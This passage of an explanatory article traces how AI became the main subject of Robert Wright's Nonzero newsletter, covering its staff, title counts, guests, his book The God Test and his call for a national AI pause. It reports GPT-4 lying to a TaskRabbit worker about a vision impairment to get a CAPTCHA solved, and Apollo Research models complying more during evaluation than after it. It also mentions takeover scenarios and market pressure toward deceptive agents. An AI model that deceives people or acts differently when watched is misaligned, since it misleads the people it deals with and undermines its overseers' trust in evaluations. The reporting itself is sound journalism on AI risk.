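Later figures are directory estimates. Sidestack lists more than 48,000 free subscribers and more than 1,000 paying ones, without a date. In about June 2026, Reletter listed only "thousands of paid subscribers". The audience has probably grown considerably since 2021, but these numbers are too imprecise to show how fast, or what share of readers pay. A thousand subscriptions at $60 a year would bring in $60,000 annually before fees and discounts. That alone would not support much of a staff, though the real number of paying subscribers may be several times higher.

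Nonzero was small in 2021. Wright advertised a job that year at $18 an hour for 20 to 40 hours a week, or $360 to $720 a week. The new employee would research, write, and help produce and promote the podcasts, and Wright wanted someone keen to turn "a small operation into a bigger one". In January 2022 he described Clark McGillis as the newsletter's graphic designer and "various other things".

The team grew to include Connor Echols as managing editor and Danny Fenster as a staff writer. Echols had reported on foreign policy at the Quincy Institute, a think tank, and Fenster was a journalist who had worked in Myanmar. McGillis became an associate producer, and Brian van Oosterum ran social media. The About page still lists this team, but the page is out of date. It describes Wright's AI book as unfinished, while Lawfare lists the book, *The God Test*, among his published works.

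Echols left in August 2025. Reletter's 2026 entry lists Wright, Petrov and Fenster as the newsletter's authors, though such a list can include people who have stopped contributing. Only Wright has a byline on the twelve posts from November 2026.

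## When did AI become a major focus?

AI became a major focus of Nonzero in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Wright had met some of the people involved decades earlier, but he told the podcaster Nathan Labenz, in Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, that before ChatGPT he "certainly had not been keeping track of AI".

### Hinton, Yudkowsky and other early encounters

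In 1983, Wright was researching an article on AI for *The Wilson Quarterly* when a researcher told him that Geoffrey Hinton was the man to see for "the gospel about neural networks". Most of the field was trying to make machines reason by manipulating symbols, much as a mathematician does. Hinton wanted to connect huge numbers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that would all work at once. Wright's article, published in the Winter 1984 issue, described Hinton's approach as one that "some tout as the new wave in AI".

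Wright now thinks he got the main point backwards. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming that people would have to explain to a machine what words mean. Today's language models instead develop their own system for representing meaning as they learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. He writes that most AI researchers in 1983 shared his assumption, and he isn't sure that even Hinton saw the whole picture. He noticed the mistake only in 2023, when he reread the article and watched a 2018 lecture by Hinton.

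Bloggingheads.tv covered AI now and then, mostly in conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The science writer John Horgan interviewed him there in 2008, and it "didn't go well", according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also talked to him there, as Aaronson wrote in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They mainly discussed quantum physics and the singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI improves too fast for people to follow.

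Wright himself talked with Yudkowsky in 2010. He remembers Yudkowsky as "still kind of in transition from singularity enthusiast to doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The conversation made little difference to what Wright covered over the next twelve years. In 2022, only three NonZero Newsletter titles named AI: "Is Google's AI conscious?" in June, "The AI revolution is here" in August and "Out-of-control AIs are here" in December. Wright reissued the 2010 recording for paying subscribers on 28 April 2023 as *Golden Oldie [2010]: AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*. By then AI was in the newsletter nearly every week.

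### "OK, it's time to freak out about AI"

Wright published an essay with that title in mid-March 2023. Some readers found the headline too breathless, and he replied in the comments on the NonZero Newsletter that he meant people should recognise the danger and start thinking about it, not "take leave of" their senses. He wanted them to ask, among other things, who decides which texts companies use to train AI. A reader proposed building an AI that would teach cognitive empathy. Wright liked the idea but thought philanthropists would need to fund it, since neither companies nor governments could be relied on to build it.

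On 24 March, Wright (2023), in *Earthling*, wrote of "this newsletter's anxiety" about AI as if regular readers already knew of it.

The essay had ended with a story about GPT-4. Researchers told the model to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether the model was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

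Wright later decided that the lie was less important than the ability it required. The model seemed to have some representation of what the worker believed and how the worker would react to the truth. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Wright considered it a form of cognitive empathy, the subject of a book he was writing, so he investigated further.

### The false-belief test and the jealous student

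Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, had already given several GPT models a standard test of theory of mind. The NonZero Newsletter's *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!* explains the test with a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." The test-taker knows the bag contains popcorn and has to say what someone who can't see inside will expect to find. The right answer is chocolate. Small children often fail because they assume everyone knows what they know.

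The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of these problems, which Kosinski compared to the performance of a three-and-a-half-year-old. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, and GPT-3.5 solved 90% that November, about as well as a seven-year-old. GPT-4 solved 95%.

In *Transcript of "A Chat with ChatGPT-4"*, Wright made up a harder problem of his own, in which a teacher tells a student, "I guess I've heard worse answers, but I can't remember when." GPT-4 answered that the student might feel embarrassed. Wright then asked about a classmate who is attracted to that student's girlfriend. GPT-4's list of possibilities began with "Schadenfreude", pleasure at someone else's misfortune. It explained that the humiliation might lower the student's standing or make the girlfriend reconsider the relationship.

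Three years later, Wright said that this answer had made him think "oh sh-t". *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls it a one-word answer, but the transcript lists five possibilities: schadenfreude, a chance to impress the girlfriend, sympathy, indifference, and worry that she might be upset. Wright told the model that he would have stopped after the second. A list that includes both pleasure and sympathy is hard to get wrong, so the exchange is weaker evidence than the retelling suggests. Still, the model worked out why this particular classmate might be pleased without a hint from Wright.

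Wright claimed only that GPT-4 behaved as if it had a model of other minds, not that it had any experience of them, and he thought the behaviour was what mattered. GPT-4 had told him that it lacked a "true" theory of mind because it wasn't conscious. Wright pointed out that people also have to infer one another's thoughts from words and expressions. He added that an AI trained on texts denying AI consciousness would deny being conscious whether it was or not.

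Critics often objected that language models were "stochastic parrots" that repeated statistical patterns in language without understanding it. One reader of Wright's post was unsurprised by the results, because people are predictable and the training texts are full of people guessing what others think. Kosinski had instead argued that because those texts are full of characters with different beliefs, a model that can keep track of who believes what will predict the text better. Wright thought engineers were in effect reverse-engineering the human mind without trying to.

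Kosinski's argument explains why a model would benefit from theory of mind, but high scores on false-belief problems can't prove that it has one, because psychologists have used these problems for decades and a model may have read many of them. New situations like Wright's classroom are better evidence, though one conversation is a small sample. Doubts about theory of mind matter less to Wright's worry about deception, because the TaskRabbit worker solved the CAPTCHA whether or not GPT-4 understood anything.

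Wright also turned the exchange into a 27-minute podcast with synthetic voices for both speakers. In *AI 6 Agents of Change*, part of his regular AI news roundup, Zvi Mowshowitz found it boring.

### Counting the titles

The table shows how many titles in the newsletter's yearly lists mention AI, a chatbot, an AI company or the head of one, as a check on when AI became a major focus. It leaves out audio readings of essays, and it does not count Elon Musk as the head of an AI company, because Wright often wrote about him for other reasons.

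| Yearly list | Titles | Titles naming AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 258 | 3 | 1% |
| 2023 | 232 | 46 | 20% |
| 2024 | 172 | 32 | 19% |
| 2026, to May | 64 | 21 | 33% |

Within 2023, the share of titles naming AI also rose, from 8% (4 of 51) before "OK, it's time to freak out about AI" to 23% (42 of 181) from that post onwards. The four earlier titles include "ChatGPT's Epic Shortcoming" and "Power in the Age of AI", a conversation with Paul Scharre, so Wright's interest was already growing before GPT-4 came out.

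Thirteen of the 2023 titles are podcast titles that list several topics, which makes a mention of AI more likely. Without them, the share of titles naming AI that year falls to 15%, still far above 2022. Coverage of war also left less room for AI. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, only 6 of the year's remaining 43 titles named AI.

There are no figures for 2021 or 2025, and the 2026 list stops in May. The gap in 2021 probably doesn't affect the date, since the years on either side have almost no AI titles. Counting titles also misses AI items inside The Earthling. One September 2023 issue had a title about a RAND report on Ukraine, and only the companion podcast's title shows that it also covered "insidious AI girlfriends". The count also misses some whole episodes about AI, such as "Is the Singularity Near?" in 2026.

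AI remained prominent later in 2026. Five of the twelve posts the NonZero Newsletter published from 3 to 24 November have AI in the title, and two more are about Jensen Huang's resignation from the chipmaker Nvidia.

### How AI became a question about China

Since announcing the Apocalypse Aversion Project, Wright had argued that countries must cooperate against threats they all face, and he applied this argument to AI. In *The world's very big AI test*, published on 21 April 2023, Wright (2023) cited signs that others were starting to agree. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected that the world would eventually need AI treaties, and *The Economist* had proposed an international agency for AI, perhaps modelled on the one for atomic energy.

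A few weeks later, Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and many others signed a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors objected that people misusing AI were a more likely danger than an AI acting on its own, and would do harm much sooner. In *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?*, Wright (2023) agreed that this was probably true, but argued that lesser harms, such as attacks on power grids or floods of divisive bots, could together cause turmoil that no country would escape. He thought governing AI would require new national and international laws. Even without a threat of extinction, he wrote, this was "enough to make you want to press pause".

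International law of that kind needs the two leading AI powers to agree. Five days later, in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, Wright (2023) called a cold war between them "a recipe for apocalypse". *The Washington Post* also ran the essay. He returned to the subject in November 2024, in an episode with Labenz that Bloggingheads.tv describes as a response to Amodei's "recent ideological self-disclosure". By early 2025 Wright was telling listeners that the United States and China "urgently need to open a serious dialogue about AI".

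Amodei has argued that America must stay ahead of China for AI to develop safely. Wright told Fortune in June 2026 that this was a "suicidal ideology", although he considered Amodei more sincere than most of his peers. He told Labenz that the race to superintelligence was itself dangerous, because a country that expected to lose might bomb the leader's data centres or attack them with malware. He wanted America to recognise that China feels threatened too, and to maintain close business and scientific ties with it so that each country could see more of what the other was doing.

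Labenz made the best case he could for Anthropic, which was that making advanced AI safe may be so hard that people need powerful AI to help. A company with a lead of three to six months, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, could spend that time on safety before its rivals caught up. Wright wasn't persuaded. He complained that Anthropic had only just proposed to start studying how a pause might work, and said, "Surely this isn't the first time it's occurred to you."

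That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's preparations, but it doesn't rebut the case for having a lead if negotiations fail. The point about sabotage is a stronger objection, because a few months' lead is useful only if the rival lets the leader keep it.

### The range of guests

Wright's AI guests disagree about how powerful and how dangerous the technology is. Connor Leahy came on in 2023 to discuss the risk of extinction, and Max Tegmark recorded *How to Not Lose Control of AI* with Wright. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US appeared in February 2026 and again that July, when the NonZero Newsletter listed "Was the 'Pacing' letter too small an ask?" among their topics. In September 2025, *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse* (Wright, 2025) compared Yudkowsky's account of a sudden takeover with an alternative that the researcher David Krueger calls "gradual disempowerment".

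Other guests think people overrate AI. Narayanan came on in 2024 for an episode called "AI Snake Oil". In January 2026, Wright debated Emily Bender, the linguist who coined the term "stochastic parrots", and Alex Hanna, her co-author on *The AI Con*. They argued about whether the term still fits, according to Bloggingheads.tv.

Wright also talked to optimists. He debated techno-optimism with the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in January 2024, and that April he talked to Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. The NonZero Newsletter lists one of his topics with Kelly as whether doomers "think too highly of thinking".

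Timothy B. Lee is the AI journalist who appears most often in the lists for 2023, 2024 and early 2026, with eight conversations. In *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?* (Wright, 2023), he explained why he doubted both the singularity and a sudden collapse in jobs. Wright became more alarmed about AI over these years, but he regularly had hour-long conversations with Lee, who disagreed with that alarm.

### *The God Test*

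Wright was under contract for the book on cognitive empathy when he tried GPT-4. That book has not appeared. His next published book was *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning*, which went on sale on 23 June 2026.

Cognitive empathy is still important in Wright's coverage of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, dark surprises. Wright replies that AI's theory of mind was itself a surprise, and that AI could come to understand people better than people understand AI. He also cites a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo let models find a fake memo saying that they were still under evaluation and would not be deployed if they failed. They also learned that the evaluators wanted behaviour that conflicted with their original instructions.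 Several did what the evaluators wanted more often during the evaluation than after it.

Wright also argues in the book that customers may reward deception even if AI doesn't develop it unprompted. "Evolution asks not what traits are possible, but what traits get selected," he writes, and he expects the market to do much of the selecting. Someone who uses an AI agent to negotiate a price doesn't want it to reveal how badly they need the deal. The example is convincing, but the customer also wants the agent to be honest with them. How dangerous this pressure is depends on whether companies can train a model to keep a client's secrets without also teaching it to deceive the client.

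Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, treat the arrival of AI as a major threshold in the history of life. Wright expects the world to eventually have some kind of "global brain" that links people and machines. Countries can build it slowly and together, or hastily in a crisis. The title refers to biblical tests in which people are saved if they improve their conduct.

Labenz praised the book's "really impressive tour and synthesis" of AI research and put Wright in the top tier of American journalists on the subject. He isn't a neutral reviewer, since he was on Nonzero three times in 2024, but he did press Wright on China. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, the hosts of the podcast *Increments*, were less friendly. They compared their interview to two ordinary people trying to fight the strongman Eddie Hall, and promised to "gang up on" Wright. Wright posted the full interview, which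 runs an hour and 48 minutes, on his own feed as *AI, Evolution, and The God Test*.

### The call for a national pause

Wright was already arguing for slower AI development in February 2026, in a conversation with Nikita Petrov listed at Bloggingheads.tv. In April, he discussed the Pause AI movement with subscribers in *NonZero Member Zoom Call* (Wright, 2026). By September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others had made new commitments related to a slowdown. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026) examined these commitments.

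On 20 November, Wright published "It's Time to Start Governing AI". Its subtitle says that "a national AI pause is needed" and that the arguments against one "don't hold water". He had spent much of the year answering such arguments: that China would take the lead, that safety research needs more powerful AI, and that researchers already understand their models well enough.

The argument about China is the hardest for supporters of a national pause to answer, because a pause in one country doesn't stop development in another. In June, Wright had told Fortune that AI safety depended on global coordination. A national pause is consistent with that view if it is meant to make an international agreement easier, as a first concession can in a negotiation. If China kept developing AI, the pausing country would have to decide how long it could wait.

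Four days after the essay, Wright released a 90-minute conversation with Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan and regards AI as a "normal technology".
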